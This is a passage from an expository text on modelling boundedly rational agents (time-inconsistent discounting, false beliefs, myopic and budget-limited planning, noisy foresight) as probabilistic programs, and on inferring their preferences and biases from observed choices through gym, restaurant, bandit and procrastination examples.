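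A small error can be enough to make such an agent behave like a fully Naive one. In the gym example with δ = 1, no noise and a true β of 0.5, exercising is worth −16 + 0.5 × 30 = −1 once the agent is at the gym, so it goes home. At the start, it expects to exercise if −16 + 30β̂ > 0, or β̂ > 0.533. An agent that believes its β is 0.54 therefore buys the membership and wastes it, as a fully Naive agent would, while one that believes its β is 0.53 stays at home. With softmax noise, the probability of buying rises gradually with β̂ instead of jumping, but an observer may still struggle to tell slight overconfidence from complete naivety after seeing one such choice.

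### Whether imagined choices contain noise

In Evans and colleagues' program, softmax noise affects both the agent's real choices and the later choices it imagines. Skalse and Abate add noise only to the present choice. Their Naive agent expects to follow the best plan without error, so it values buying at 1 and buys with probability 0.73 instead of 0.68. Their Sophisticated agent is certain it would go home from the gym, so it values buying at −1 and buys with probability 0.27 instead of 0.39.

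These differences are modest, but other settings produce large ones. With beta-delta weights of β = 1/2 and δ = 1, exercising and its benefits are together worth 7 when viewed from the start. A Sophisticated agent that allows for noise in its later choice expects a 27 per cent chance of exercising, so it values buying at −1 + 0.27 × 7, or 0.88, and buys 71 per cent of the time. If it imagines that choice without noise, it still buys only 27 per cent of the time.

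Noise in imagined choices also makes Naive agents underestimate how well they will choose later. Discounting shrinks the differences in utility between distant options, which makes softmax choice between them more random. Suppose a Naive agent with k = 1 and α = 1 imagines choosing between outcomes worth 10 and 0 nine steps from now. After discounting, the difference is 1, so the agent expects to choose correctly with probability 0.73. When the moment comes, the difference is 10 and it chooses correctly almost every time. The agent thus underestimates its competence for no psychological reason, while still overestimating its self-control. Skalse and Abate's version avoids this, but its agents never anticipate their own random errors. Skalse and Abate leave open which of their models fits people best.

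### When a Sophisticated agent has more than one consistent plan

Skalse and Abate prove that Naive, Sophisticated and resolute policies all exist in any *episodic* MDP, where every run ends within a fixed number of steps. Under exponential discounting, all three coincide with the ordinary optimal policy. The proofs require episodes that end because the hyperbolic weights 1, 1/2, 1/3, … sum to infinity, so endless small rewards would have infinite value.

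Naive and Sophisticated agents can choose based only on the current state. A resolute agent may also need to know how much time has passed. If it reaches the gym one step after the start, it exercises, because exercising is worth 2 by its original weights. If it had started at the gym, exercising would have been worth −1 and it would have gone home.

For Naive and resolute agents, the problem fixes a single value for each action. For Sophisticated agents it may not, because a later self can be indifferent between two actions that matter a great deal to an earlier one. Change the benefit of exercise from 30 to 32 and keep k = 1. At the gym, exercising is now worth −16 + 16, exactly as much as going home. From the start, buying is worth 1.67 if the later self will exercise and −1 if it will not. So there are two consistent policies:

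- buy, then exercise;
- stay at home, and go home from the gym if ever there.

In both solutions, every choice is the best one given the choices that would follow. An even mix of the two is not a third solution, because if the later self exercises half the time, buying is worth 0.33 and the agent should always buy, rather than buy half the time. In an ordinary MDP, a tie between the later self's options is harmless because the earlier self shares the later self's weights and is also indifferent to which option is chosen.

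Skalse and Abate break ties with a "canonical" policy, which chooses uniformly at random among equally good actions. They prove that every episodic MDP has exactly one such policy. The softmax program automatically breaks ties the same way, because it gives actions with equal utility equal probability.

When its options are nearly tied, a Sophisticated agent with little noise is very sensitive to the exact utilities. With a benefit of 31.9 it stays at home, and with 32.1 it buys and exercises. The Naive agent buys in both cases.

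### Procrastination as a program

The online book applies the same method to a task with a deadline. The agent begins in a waiting state, where it can `wait` or `work`. Working lowers the agent's utility by 1 and moves it to a reward state, where its only action is to `relax` and collect the reward a day later. Each day of waiting reduces that reward by 0.1. The task lasts ten days, so the agent must work by day nine to receive the reward.

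The book's program treats the size of the reward and the discount constant k as unknowns for an observer to infer. We can run it forwards with a reward of 4.5, k = 2 and almost no noise. An agent that doesn't discount works on day one, since waiting only lowers the reward. For a Naive discounter on day one, working at once is worth −1 + 4.5/3, or 0.50. Working tomorrow is worth −1/3 + 4.4/5, or 0.55, so the agent waits, intending to work the next day. The same comparison favours waiting every day through day eight. On day nine, putting the work off until tomorrow is no longer useful. The reward has fallen to 3.7, but working is still worth 0.23, so the agent works.

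A Sophisticated agent reasons backwards from the deadline. It knows it would work on day nine, so it would wait on days seven and eight. On day six, waiting would mean a three-day delay, so it would work then. By the same reasoning, it would also work on days four and two. It therefore waits on day one. It works on day two because it knows it would not carry out a plan to work on day three.

On day one, the Naive agent prefers tomorrow by only about 0.05, so it waits consistently only if α is high. At α = 1 it would work on the first day about half the time. It almost always waits at α = 1,000, one of the values the book considers for its observer. An observer who ruled out discounting would take this waiting as evidence that the agent did not want the reward.

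The Naive agent in this example does the work only because there is a deadline. Without one, it would wait until the reward was no longer worth the effort. Hyndman and Bisin (2021) find a similar result in a continuous-time model in which the effort required fluctuates and the agent waits for it to be low. Without a deadline, their Naive agents never complete the task, while their Sophisticated agents behave like time-consistent agents who receive a smaller reward for finishing.

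## Limiting what the agent knows and computes

The Naive agent at the gym misjudges only its own later choices. It knows what a membership costs and what exercise will do for it, and it considers every possible future before it acts. People often lack both the knowledge and the patience to do this. A modeller can limit the agent's knowledge by giving it a belief in place of the true state, and its computation by cutting short its simulation of the future.

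### The closed noodle shop

As in any POMDP, the agent holds a belief about the state, which Evans and colleagues write as p(s). The agent updates it on each observation o by Bayes' rule:

p(s | o) ∝ p(s) × p(o | s)

Here p(o | s) is the probability of observing o if s is the true state. The agent's choice now depends on its belief, and its expected utility is an average over the states it considers possible.

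Suppose a diner stands outside a donut shop, where a donut is worth 4. A noodle shop round the corner serves noodles worth 10, but the diner can't see from the street whether it is open. Walking there subtracts 1 from the diner's payoff. If the noodle shop is closed, the diner can walk back for a donut, which is then worth 3.

```
// the world
var choices = { street: ['donut', 'walk'], door: ['noodles', 'back'] };
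var next = { donut: 'end', walk: 'door', noodles: 'end', back: 'end' };
var worth = { donut: 4, walk: -1, noodles: 10, back: 3 };
var utility = function(shop, action) {
  return (action === 'noodles' && shop === 'closed') ? 0 : worth[action];
};
var look = function(shop, place) {
  return place === 'door' ? shop : 'nothing';
};

// the agent
var alpha = 100;
var update = function(belief, place, seen) {
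  return Infer({ model() {
    var shop = sample(belief);
    condition(look(shop, place) === seen);
    return shop;
  }});
};

var act = function(belief, place) {
  return Infer({ model() {
    var action = uniformDraw(choices[place]);
    factor(alpha * expectedUtility(belief, action));
    return action;
  }});
};

var expectedUtility = function(belief, action) {
  return expectation(Infer({ model() {
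    var shop = sample(belief);            // imagine a state
    var now = utility(shop, action);
    var place = next[action];
    if (place === 'end') {
      return now;
    } else {
      var seen = look(shop, place);       // imagine seeing it
      var nextBelief = update(belief, place, seen);
      var nextAction = sample(act(nextBelief, place));
      return now + expectedUtility(nextBelief, nextAction);
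    }
  }}));
};

act(Categorical({ vs: ['open', 'closed'], ps: [0.9, 0.1] }), 'street');
```

This diner is 90 per cent sure that the shop is open. Walking there is worth −1 + 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 3, or 8.3, so the diner sets off. If the shop is closed, the diner reads the sign, corrects the belief and walks back. The diner ends up with 2, whereas a donut at the start would have given 4. The diner still planned well and updated correctly. An observer who assumed that the diner knew the shop was closed would have to attribute the detour to noise or to a preference for walking.

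The diner makes the trip whenever the probability of finding the shop open is above 2/7 (about 0.29). Part of the trip's value comes from being able to read the sign. A diner who expected to reach the door and still not know whether the shop was open would need a probability above 0.5. The program captures this because the imagined later self receives `nextBelief`, which depends on what the diner would see at the door. If a programmer passed `shop` instead, the diner would expect to know the truth at the next step without looking, and would never make a detour to gather information.

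Bayes' rule can correct a false belief only if the agent gave the truth some prior probability. If the diner is certain that the shop is open, no run of `update` satisfies the `condition` when the sign reads "closed", and the inference fails. Modellers therefore usually make a stubborn agent assign a very small, nonzero prior probability to being wrong.

The belief is also a natural place to limit memory. According to the online book, a visitor walking round a big city forgets where most of the restaurants were, while a POMDP agent never forgets. Suppose the diner's belief drifts a tenth of the way back to its starting point each day. The day after seeing the closed sign, the diner gives the shop a 9 per cent chance of being open, and after four days a 31 per cent chance. That is above 2/7, so the diner walks to the closed shop again.

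Evans and colleagues combine beliefs with discounting by giving `act` a delay as well, so one agent can be both misinformed and time-inconsistent. This matters because false beliefs and time inconsistency can produce the same behaviour. A Sophisticated agent may take a long route to avoid a donut shop, and someone else may take the same route to reach a noodle shop they don't know is closed.

### Ignoring distant rewards

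A *Reward-myopic* agent acts as if the world will end in C steps. A programmer can write one by taking the program for the Naive discounter and replacing the weight 1/(1 + kd) with 1 for delays below C and 0 from C onwards. The recursion can then stop at C, which saves computation. The agent plans again after each real step, so the cutoff moves forward with it. For example, in a task of a thousand steps with C = 5, the agent considers only the rewards from steps 1 to 5 when it plans its first move, and only those from steps 2 to 6 when it plans its second.

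Like the Naive discounter, this agent wrongly predicts its later choices, but it can make the opposite mistake. In the gym example, the Naive discounter buys a membership and then doesn't exercise. With C = 2, this agent sees the costs of buying and exercising at the start but not the benefits, so it goes home. If someone gave it a membership, it would exercise, because the benefits are close enough to count once it is at the gym.

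The book tests myopic agents mainly on *bandits*, problems in which the agent repeatedly chooses between "arms" whose payoffs it may not know. In one example, the first arm always gives chocolate. The second gives either champagne every time or nothing every time, and the agent thinks champagne has a probability of 0.3. Suppose champagne is worth 20, chocolate is worth 10, and the agent has ten pulls. Choosing chocolate every time is worth 100. Trying the second arm once and then keeping the better arm has an expected value of 0.3 × 200 + 0.7 × 90 = 123, so the agent should try the second arm first.

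With C = 2, the agent values two chocolates at 20 and trying the second arm at 0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × 10 = 19, so it takes the chocolate. It faces much the same comparison before every pull, so it never finds out about the champagne. With C = 3, the values are 30 and 32, and it tries the second arm at once.

Noise in its choices can help the short-sighted agent. At α = 1, the gap between 20 and 19 makes it try the second arm about a quarter of the time, and one try is enough to show which arm is better. This is why even an agent with C = 1 does well on many bandits. In the book's test, such an agent with α = 10 chose between an arm that gave a reward of 1.5 a quarter of the time and one that gave 1 half of the time. Its average reward over 100 pulls was close to 0.5, the most an agent who knew the odds could expect. The result depends on the task, because reaching a good arm in a bandit takes no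 long plan. The same agent would fail to climb a mountain, because the climb gets more painful until the summit.

### Ignoring what it will learn

An *Update-myopic* agent counts all future rewards but assumes that it will stop learning after C steps. In the diner's program, once both functions have a delay argument, this takes one changed line:

```
var nextBelief = delay < C ? update(belief, place, seen) : belief;
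```

The agent does keep learning, so it is wrong about its later self, much like the Naive discounter. With C = 1 it handles the champagne correctly, because one pull reveals all there is to know.

An Update-myopic agent goes wrong when one observation is too weak to change its choice but several would. Suppose a safe arm pays 0.7 on every pull. A risky arm has probability 0.2 of being good, in which case it pays 1 every time. Otherwise it is ordinary and pays 1 half of the time. The risky arm's expected value starts at 0.6 per pull. A win raises it to 0.67, still below 0.7, and a loss lowers it to 0.5. An agent with C = 1 therefore calculates no benefit from trying the risky arm once. It pulls the safe arm a hundred times and collects 70.

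Two wins would raise the risky arm's expected value to 0.75. An agent that pulled it until the first loss and then switched would average about 75.7 over the hundred pulls. This agent gains 30 if the arm is good and loses only about 0.4 if it is ordinary. With C = 2, the Update-myopic agent would also try the risky arm.

Bandits like this are not typical. The book cites work showing that myopic updating is optimal in some bandits and good in most, and that it fits people's choices well in bandits where each pull either wins or loses. The book also compares the myopic agent with the optimal one, and the two scored about the same, but the test was only ten repeats of a five-pull bandit.

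The agent does worse when it must travel before it can learn. In the book's Restaurant Search problem, a visitor knows of a restaurant of quality 3. Two neighbouring restaurants are further away, one of quality 5 and the other of quality 0, and the visitor can tell which is which only by walking up to them. An optimal visitor goes to look. An Update-myopic visitor with a low cutoff expects that it still won't be able to tell them apart when it arrives, so it values each at 2.5 and may settle for the known restaurant.

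### Planning until the budget runs out

Both cutoffs count steps, but a person who plans a route usually stops because it has taken enough thought. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, model that directly. Their agent has a goal, searches for a way to reach it, gives up after a while, follows whatever partial plan it has found, and searches again when the plan runs out. In outline:

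```
var step = function(state, plan, goal) {
  var current = covers(plan, state) ? plan
              : search(state, goal, sampleBudget());
  return { action: first(current), plan: rest(current) };
};
```

The budget is the largest number of states the agent will examine in one search. The program draws it from a negative binomial distribution, which counts the successes in a series of random trials before the r-th failure. Each success means the agent is willing to examine one more state. With r = 2 and a 95 per cent chance of success in each trial, the budget averages 38 states. Very small and very large budgets are both rare.

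The search is a noisy version of A*, a standard algorithm that scores each state by f, the cost of reaching it plus an estimate of the remaining cost. Ordinary A* always examines the state with the lowest f next, but this agent picks the next state with probability proportional to exp(−f/γ). At γ = 1, it picks a state with f = 10 over one with f = 12 about 88 per cent of the time. Only the planning is random, and the agent carries out the resulting plan exactly.

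In one of the paper's examples, the agent wants a gem behind locked doors. It uses its only key on a door that brings it nearer to the gem, without noticing that it needed to collect two other keys first, and now it can't reach the gem. A softmax agent would make this mistake only by randomly choosing a worse action, but this agent makes it because it stopped searching for a plan too soon. Its route still shows which goal it was pursuing.

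Reward-myopia could not explain the route either. The only reward is the gem, so until the gem is within C steps, every move looks equally good to a Reward-myopic agent and it wanders. The limited searcher heads for intermediate states because it roughly estimates that they are closer to the gem. The model therefore relies on the observer having a good guess at how people make this estimate. It also draws the budget from the same distribution whatever is at stake, whereas people presumably think longer about buying a house than about buying a sandwich.

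Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared their method with Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards by assuming that the agent follows a noisy optimal policy. They report that their method inferred goals more accurately across a range of planning problems, including when the agent backtracked or failed, and often with orders of magnitude less computation. Much of this reduction comes from using a particle filter, an approximate algorithm that extends each guessed plan only when the agent has reached the end of it.

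In this model, the budget is a nuisance variable that the observer averages over. In *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023), the observer instead infers the budget together with the agent's goals. The agent runs an algorithm that improves its answer with each pass, and the budget is an unobserved variable that sets the number of passes.

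An observer can infer an agent's computing budget from its moves. The agent on the line of whole numbers earns 1 for each action taken at 3. If each pass of the algorithm looks one action further ahead, the agent needs four passes to see the reward from 0, three from 1 and two from 2. For this algorithm, a budget of n passes is the same as a Reward-myopic cutoff of n. At 0, an agent with four passes always moves right, while one with two passes moves right only a third of the time, by chance. An observer who thought the two budgets equally likely and saw a move to the right from 0 would become 75 per cent sure of the larger one. An agent that moves inconsistently at 0 and 1 but always moves right at 2 probably has a budget of two.

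Jacob and colleagues tested the model on three tasks: inferring where people were going from their routes, inferring what speakers meant from what they said, and predicting the next move in human chess games. The model matched or outperformed softmax models. The inferred budgets correlated with players' skill, their partners' skill and the difficulty of the task. These correlations are encouraging, although a fitted α would probably rise with skill too. Mistakes that cluster where a good move takes many steps to find would be better evidence for a budget.

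### Stopping an inference early

Planning in these programs is a form of inference, so inference that stops early might represent a person with limited time to think. Shan and Kiselyov propose a general scheme of this kind in *Theory of mind and bounded rationality without interpretive overhead*. A program with random choices represents a rational agent's beliefs and desires, and an approximate inference algorithm running on it represents a boundedly rational agent. An approximate algorithm that draws samples is itself a program with random choices, so one person's rough reasoning can contain a model of another's.

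For example, suppose Tom imagines one meal at each restaurant instead of calculating expected utilities. He goes where the imagined meal is better and tosses a coin if they are equally good. The Italian and French meals each come out better 22 per cent of the time, and the rest are ties. So he goes to each restaurant half of the time, even though the French one has the higher expected utility. The more meals he imagines, the more often he chooses the French restaurant.

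One-sample Tom considers only which of two imagined meals is better, not by how much. He would therefore still go to the Italian restaurant half of the time when a bad meal could put him in hospital, whereas softmax Tom almost never risked it. One-sample Tom also neglects rare disasters, because he seldom imagines them.

Shan and Kiselyov apply the scheme to a driver who wants to bribe a police officer without saying so outright. The driver chooses a sentence that may have an innocent reading, a guilty one or both. In the model, listeners interpret a sentence by sampling its readings. The officer takes five samples and a court takes twenty. If each sample has a one-in-ten chance of finding the innocent reading, the officer misses it 59 per cent of the time and the court only 12 per cent. An ambiguous sentence can therefore convey the offer to a corrupt officer and still leave the court with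 reasonable doubt if an honest officer brings a case.

In their simulation, bribing drivers chose ambiguous sentences 30 per cent of the time, and innocent drivers 21 per cent. The example shows that the nesting works, but Shan and Kiselyov do not compare it with what real drivers, officers or courts do.

### Patient people with poor foresight

All these limits make people look short-sighted, which raises a doubt about the discounting models. Gabaix and Laibson (2017), in *Myopia and Discounting*, show that someone who cares about the future as much as the present can still behave like a hyperbolic discounter because distant events are hard to picture. They compare such a person to a driver who brakes too late because he mistakes a deep pothole for a shallow one, not because he cares less about future bumps.

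Their agent imagines an event t days away and gets a signal of how good it will be. The signal is right on average but contains noise, whose variance is σ²t and so grows steadily with the delay. The agent also knows how good events of this kind usually are, a normal distribution with mean μ and variance v. Bayes' rule combines the two:

estimate = μ + D(t) × (signal − μ), where D(t) = 1/(1 + kt) and k = σ²/v

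This D(t) is the hyperbolic discount curve, where k now measures how noisy the agent's foresight is. If μ = 0, the agent's estimates are on average the values that a hyperbolic discounter with the same k would assign, so its preferences reverse in the same way. It switches to the earlier reward because it can now foresee that reward accurately, while its foresight of the later one is still noisy.

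But this agent has no reason to commit itself, because when its choice changes, its later self knows more, and its earlier self would want the better-informed choice to stand. The Sophisticated discounter, by contrast, would give something up to pre-commit.

A Naive discounter, like an agent with poor foresight, would give up nothing for a commitment, so unwillingness to commit is not enough to identify poor foresight. The Naive agent expects no change of mind, so it should also see no value in keeping its options open, whereas the noisy forecaster should see some. Suppose the forecaster must pick one of two events three days away, with k = 1, so that D = 1/4. Waiting until the day, when it can see both clearly, improves the expected result by 0.28√v, where √v is the usual spread of such events, so it would give up to that much for the delay.

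| Offer | Naive discounter | Sophisticated discounter | Noisy forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay to remove a later option | No | Yes, if it expects temptation | No |
| Pay to keep a choice open | No | No | Yes |
| Learn exactly how good each outcome will be | No change | No change | Preferences stop reversing |

The estimates also shrink towards μ, whereas discounting shrinks values towards zero. If events of some kind are usually worth 10 and a particular one is worth 4, a discounter with k = 1 values it at 1 from three days away. The noisy forecaster values it at 8.5 on average, which is too high. Someone who repeatedly overrates mediocre events when they are far off probably has trouble forecasting them.

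Gabaix and Laibson predict that people will act more patiently when they have more experience of a choice, more time to think or a better picture of the future. They cite monkeys that seemed to discount by 10 per cent a second in an abstract computer task but hardly at all in a foraging task with the same timing. A fixed discount rate cannot explain that difference. They also cite a programme that explained to older workers the benefits of claiming Social Security later. One year on, it had reduced early retirement by four percentage points. This evidence is less decisive, because someone who does discount the future but had a false belief about the benefits would respond the same way.

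Poor foresight doesn't explain Fred the smoker's behaviour well. He knows his cravings and throws away his own cigarettes, which a noisy forecaster would have no reason to do. Gabaix and Laibson accept that noisy foresight exists alongside true present bias, so a person may have some of each, and the mixture affects what would help them. Better information should be enough for someone who merely forecasts badly, and their last-moment choice is the best guide to what they want. But Fred already has the information, and he is trying to prevent his last-moment choice.

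## Inferring preferences, beliefs and biases together

An observer doesn't know in advance whether a stranger is more like Fred or more like a patient person with poor foresight, and must infer both the stranger's biases and preferences from one set of choices. In the restaurant program, only Tom's taste was unknown, but the same method works if the observer treats everything that defines the agent as unknown.

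### Everything that defines the agent

The online book collects the unknowns in a list called θ:

θ = (U, α, b₀, k, ν, C)

Here b₀ is the agent's initial belief, ν indicates whether the agent is Naive or Sophisticated, and the other symbols have their earlier meanings. An agent that doesn't discount has k = 0, and an agent with no limit on how far it looks ahead has C = ∞.

Each value of θ fully specifies an agent, which the programs in the earlier sections can run. For simplicity, the book lets C stand for either the Reward-myopic or the Update-myopic cutoff, though a modeller could include both. Evans and colleagues (2016) use a shorter list of parameters, without a cutoff, and give each an independent uniform prior over a limited range.

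Suppose the observer has a record of the states s, the agent's observations o and its actions a at steps 0 to n. By Bayes' rule, the probability of θ given this record is proportional to the prior P(θ) times the probability of the record if θ is true. The second term is a product of three factors for each step: the probability that the world moved into state sᵢ, the probability that the agent then saw oᵢ, and the probability that it chose aᵢ. The first two factors describe the world. They are the same for every θ, so they cancel when the observer normalises. Only the choices remain:

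P(θ | record) ∝ P(θ) × ∏ᵢ P(aᵢ | sᵢ, bᵢ, θ)

Each factor in the product is a softmax probability that the agent's program already computes. The belief bᵢ is what an agent who started with b₀ would believe after seeing everything up to step i. The observer computes it by running the agent's belief updates, which requires knowing what the agent saw. If the observer doesn't know whether the diner read the sign on the noodle shop, it has to average over both possibilities.

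The formula contains k but no delay d, because a Naive or Sophisticated agent makes every real choice at delay 0. The observer can therefore call the same function in the same way on day one and on day nine. But a resolute agent keeps the weights it had at the start, so the observer would have to know when it made its plan to predict its choice.

### The gym example backwards

An observer sees someone buy a gym membership and then go home without exercising. The program below infers what kind of agent would do this. `makeAgent` stands for the two functions of the gym program, modified to take their constants from `theta`.

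```
var record = [['start', 'buy'], ['gym', 'go home']];

Infer({ model() {
  var theta = {
    benefit: uniformDraw([0, 30]),
    alpha: uniformDraw([0.1, 1]),
    k: uniformDraw([0, 1]),
    naive: flip(0.5)
  };
  var act = makeAgent(theta);
  map(function(step) {
    observe(act(step[0], 0), step[1]);   // delay is always 0
  }, record);
  return theta;
}});
```

It is easier to follow the result a few agents at a time. With the utilities of Skalse and Abate, where the benefit of exercise is 30, the probabilities are:

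| Agent | Buys | Then goes home | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive, k = 1, α = 1 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Sophisticated, k = 1, α = 1 | 0.39 | 0.73 | 0.28 |
| No discounting, α = 1 | almost 1 | 0.0000008 | 0.0000008 |
| No discounting, α = 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

An observer who initially thinks the agent is equally likely to be Naive or Sophisticated becomes 64 per cent sure that it is Naive, since 0.50/(0.50 + 0.28) ≈ 0.64. All of the evidence about the agent's type comes from the purchase. Once at the gym, both types face the same choice with the same weights, so the observer would be just as sure if the agent had stayed and exercised instead of going home.

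Going home is evidence against an agent that doesn't discount. Such an agent values exercising 14 more than going home, so at α = 1 it would almost never go home. But a much noisier undiscounted agent, with α = 0.1, wastes the membership with probability 0.15. If the observer gives equal prior odds to this agent and the Naive one, the noisy agent still has a probability of 23 per cent after a single episode.

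Repetition helps to separate bias from noise. If the agent wastes three memberships, the observer multiplies together the evidence from each, and the odds rise to about 40 to 1 in favour of the Naive agent. Telling Naive from Sophisticated takes longer, because each episode favours the Naive type by a factor of only 1.8, so the observer needs six wasted memberships to be 95 per cent sure. Both calculations assume that the agent learns nothing from its failures, but a real person who has wasted two memberships may start to doubt that they will use a third.

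So far the observer has known that the agent values the benefits of exercise at 30. Suppose instead that this value is equally likely to be 30 or 0, and that α = 1. An observer who rules out discounting will conclude that the agent doesn't care about the benefits. An agent that cared would go home less than once in a million visits, whereas one that didn't would buy by mistake 27 per cent of the time and then go home. If the observer thinks the agent is equally likely to be a Naive discounter or not to discount, the probability that the agent cares is 48 per cent, close to the prior of 50 per cent.

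After three wasted memberships, that probability rises to 76 per cent. The observer has become more confident that the agent wants the benefits of exercise, even though it has never exercised, because an agent that didn't want them would have had to buy a membership by mistake three times. Fred's nicotine patches are the same kind of evidence.

### Donuts, salad and a closed noodle shop

Evans and colleagues ran this kind of inference on the street map from the donut example. They approximated the continuous quantities with grids of values and did exact inference on them. In one episode, an agent walks past the turning for the nearer donut shop, heads towards the vegetarian cafe and ends up in the second donut shop. Given that the two donut shops are identical and the agent knows the map, the inference implies that the agent is either very noisy or Naive.

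If the agent is Naive, its preferences must lie within a narrow range. It has to like the cafe enough to set off for it, but not so much that it would resist the donuts on the way. For example, we can replace the salad's later utility of 20 with an unknown x and keep the other numbers used earlier. Without noise, the Naive agent then sets off for the salad only if x is above 14.3, and stops at the second donut shop only if x is below 20.8.

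If an explanation fits the route only for a narrow band of utilities, that counts against it. To judge whether the agent is Naive, the observer averages the probability of the route over all the utilities that a Naive agent might have. If x could be anything from 0 to 40 before the observer sees the route, a noiseless Naive agent would take this route in only about 16 per cent of cases. The agent may instead like the second donut shop better than the first, or not know that the first is open, and either explanation requires less of a coincidence.

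Evans and colleagues compared such explanations in a version of the problem where the observer knew neither the agent's beliefs nor whether it liked the two donut shops equally. False beliefs and ordinary preferences scored higher than time inconsistency. The method automatically penalises explanations that work only for a few exact settings, so it doesn't infer a bias whenever an agent takes an odd route.

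In a second episode, the agent takes the long way to the cafe and avoids the second donut shop. The observer can explain this as a Sophisticated agent avoiding temptation, but then the discount constant has to be in balance with the agent's liking for the cafe. If the agent cares little for the cafe, it should have gone straight to the nearer donut shop, whatever its k. If it likes the cafe very much and discounts only mildly, it had no reason to fear the donuts and could have taken the short route. In the numerical example, a noiseless Sophisticated agent makes the detour in these cases:

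| Discount constant k | Later utility of the salad |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13.8 to 17.0 |
| 1 | 14.7 to 20.8 |
| 2 | 15.3 to 24.9 |

An agent that values the salad's later effect at 23 would therefore make the detour with k = 2 but not with k = 1. An observer can't determine k or the utility from the detour alone, although learning one would narrow down the other. The observer needs a joint distribution because separate estimates would lose this connection.

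Beliefs and preferences are connected in the same way. The long route also leads towards the noodle shop, which is closed, though the agent may not know that. If the agent was nearly sure the shop was open, the route is most plausible when the agent likes noodles a lot. If the agent thought the shop was closed, its liking for noodles makes no difference to the route, so the observer learns nothing about that preference.

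The diner from the previous section, who chose between an immediate donut and a walk to the noodle shop, provides a numerical example. Keep the other payoffs, but let p be the diner's probability that the shop is open and N the value of the noodles. A noiseless diner then walks when p × (N − 3) is above 2. A diner who is 90 per cent sure that the shop is open walks if the noodles are worth more than about 5.2, while one who is 10 per cent sure walks only if they are worth more than 23. An observer who sees the diner walk learns that p × (N − 3) is above 2, but needs other evidence to tell whether the diner is optimistic or very fond of noodles.

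### Choosing something less often and liking it more

In the paper's third example, the agent goes to a donut shop in two of three episodes and to the vegetarian cafe in the other, taking the long route that avoids the donuts. Evans and colleagues infer a probability of 0.59 (± 0.05) that the agent prefers the cafe, meaning that the cafe has the higher total utility before discounting, whereas counting the choices would suggest that it prefers donuts.

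The detour is responsible for this. An agent that preferred donuts would have no reason to walk further to avoid them, whereas a time-inconsistent agent that preferred the cafe could easily choose donuts in the other two episodes. An observer who leaves out time inconsistency concludes that the agent prefers donuts and must attribute the detour to noise. With that much noise, the observer can make only vague predictions about the agent's next choice.

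A probability of 0.59 is close to even, and it depends on the priors. It rose when Evans and colleagues gave high noise a lower prior probability, because noise was the main rival explanation for the detour. The example is better evidence against assuming that an agent's most frequent choice is its favourite than for any firm conclusion about this agent. Evans and colleagues also asked people to judge the same episodes, to check whether the inferences were reasonable.

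### Leaving work to the last day

A task with a deadline lets the observer revise its conclusions each day. In the book's ten-day task, described earlier, the agent waits for eight days and works on the ninth, its last chance. The observer knows the costs of working and waiting but not the reward, the noise or the discount constant.

The book compares two observers. One assumes that the agent is optimal apart from softmax noise. The other gives equal prior probability to k values of 0, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4, and assumes that any agent that discounts is Naive. Both use a uniform prior over rewards of 0.5, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, and the same prior on α, with values from 0.1 to 1,000 and more weight on low noise.

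With two days left and no work done, the first observer is almost certain that the reward isn't worth the work to the agent, and gives only a 0.005 probability that the agent will work at the last minute. An optimal agent who wanted the reward would have worked on day one, so the observer treats each of the eight days of waiting as separate evidence that the agent doesn't want it. Most people who have known a student would be less certain, because students often put off work they mean to do.

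The second observer gives last-minute work a probability of about 0.2. Ignoring the noise and counting agents gives a figure close to this. Eight rewards and five values of k make 40 possible agents, and 16 of them wait for the first eight days. Of those 16, four then work: the agent with a reward of 4 and k = 2, and the agents with rewards of 6, 7 and 8 and k = 4. The other 12 never work, because the reward is too small or they discount it so heavily that it doesn't seem worth the effort even at the last minute. Four out of 16 is 0.25, and noise accounts for the difference.

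When the agent then does the work, the first observer revises almost all of its conclusions. It now infers that the reward is well above the cost, and that the agent must be extremely noisy to have passed up the reward day after day. The second observer raises its estimate of the reward but hardly changes its estimate of the noise. In the noiseless count, the average reward among the remaining agents rises from 3.0 to 6.25.

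The two observers would also make different predictions about the agent's next assignment. A very noisy agent might start on any day, while a Naive discounter with a similar reward will probably leave it to the end again. Observing a second assignment would therefore be a fairly easy way to test which observer is right.

An agent's behaviour can reveal bias even if it never finishes the task. In slides accompanying their paper, Evans and colleagues describe someone who promises to comment on a friend's draft and never does. Writing the comments lowers the agent's utility by 1, and each day the promise is outstanding lowers it slightly. The comments help more the sooner they are written. Over eight days, the agent promises immediately and then puts the work off every day. An optimal agent would either help promptly or never promise, so an observer who assumes optimality has to infer a lot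 of noise.

After the agent does nothing for seven days, both observers in this example conclude that it attaches little value to helping. The observer who allows for discounting infers a somewhat higher value, because a strong bias could also explain the delay.

### Not trying the champagne

A cutoff raises the same problem as a discount constant. If the agent in the book's champagne bandit takes the chocolate, it may like chocolate nearly as much as champagne, or it may not be looking far enough ahead to see the value of trying the other arm.

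An optimal agent with T pulls left, who values champagne at 20 and gives it a probability of 0.3, takes the chocolate first only if chocolate is worth at least 6T/(0.3T + 0.7). This threshold is 9.2 when T is 2 and 15.9 when T is 9, because the agent can benefit from a discovery for longer when more pulls remain. An observer who assumes optimality therefore infers a stronger preference for chocolate the more pulls the agent had left, even though the agent made the same choice.

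The book compares this observer with one who thinks the agent may be Reward-myopic, with a cutoff between 1 and 10 and low cutoffs more likely. Under the book's priors and without noise, the first observer's average estimate of the value of chocolate rises from 15.5 with two pulls to 19.0 with nine, while the second's rises only from 14.6 to 15.0. The second observer attributes most of the missing exploration to myopia, and its estimate of the cutoff falls slightly as the number of pulls grows.

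The same doubt arises when someone always orders from one restaurant or watches one channel. A recommender that assumes the person plans well will infer a strong preference and keep suggesting the same things. If the person has never tried the alternatives, suggesting one would serve them better.

### Adding a bias to the program

None of these examples needed a new inference method. Evans and colleagues emphasise that a modeller can write an arbitrary bias into the agent's program and automated inference will account for it when inverting the program. Most of the biases described so far took a change of about one line. The observer still draws a θ, builds the agent and weights the draw by the probability that this agent would act as the real one did. The only change to the observer is that its prior must also cover the new parameter.

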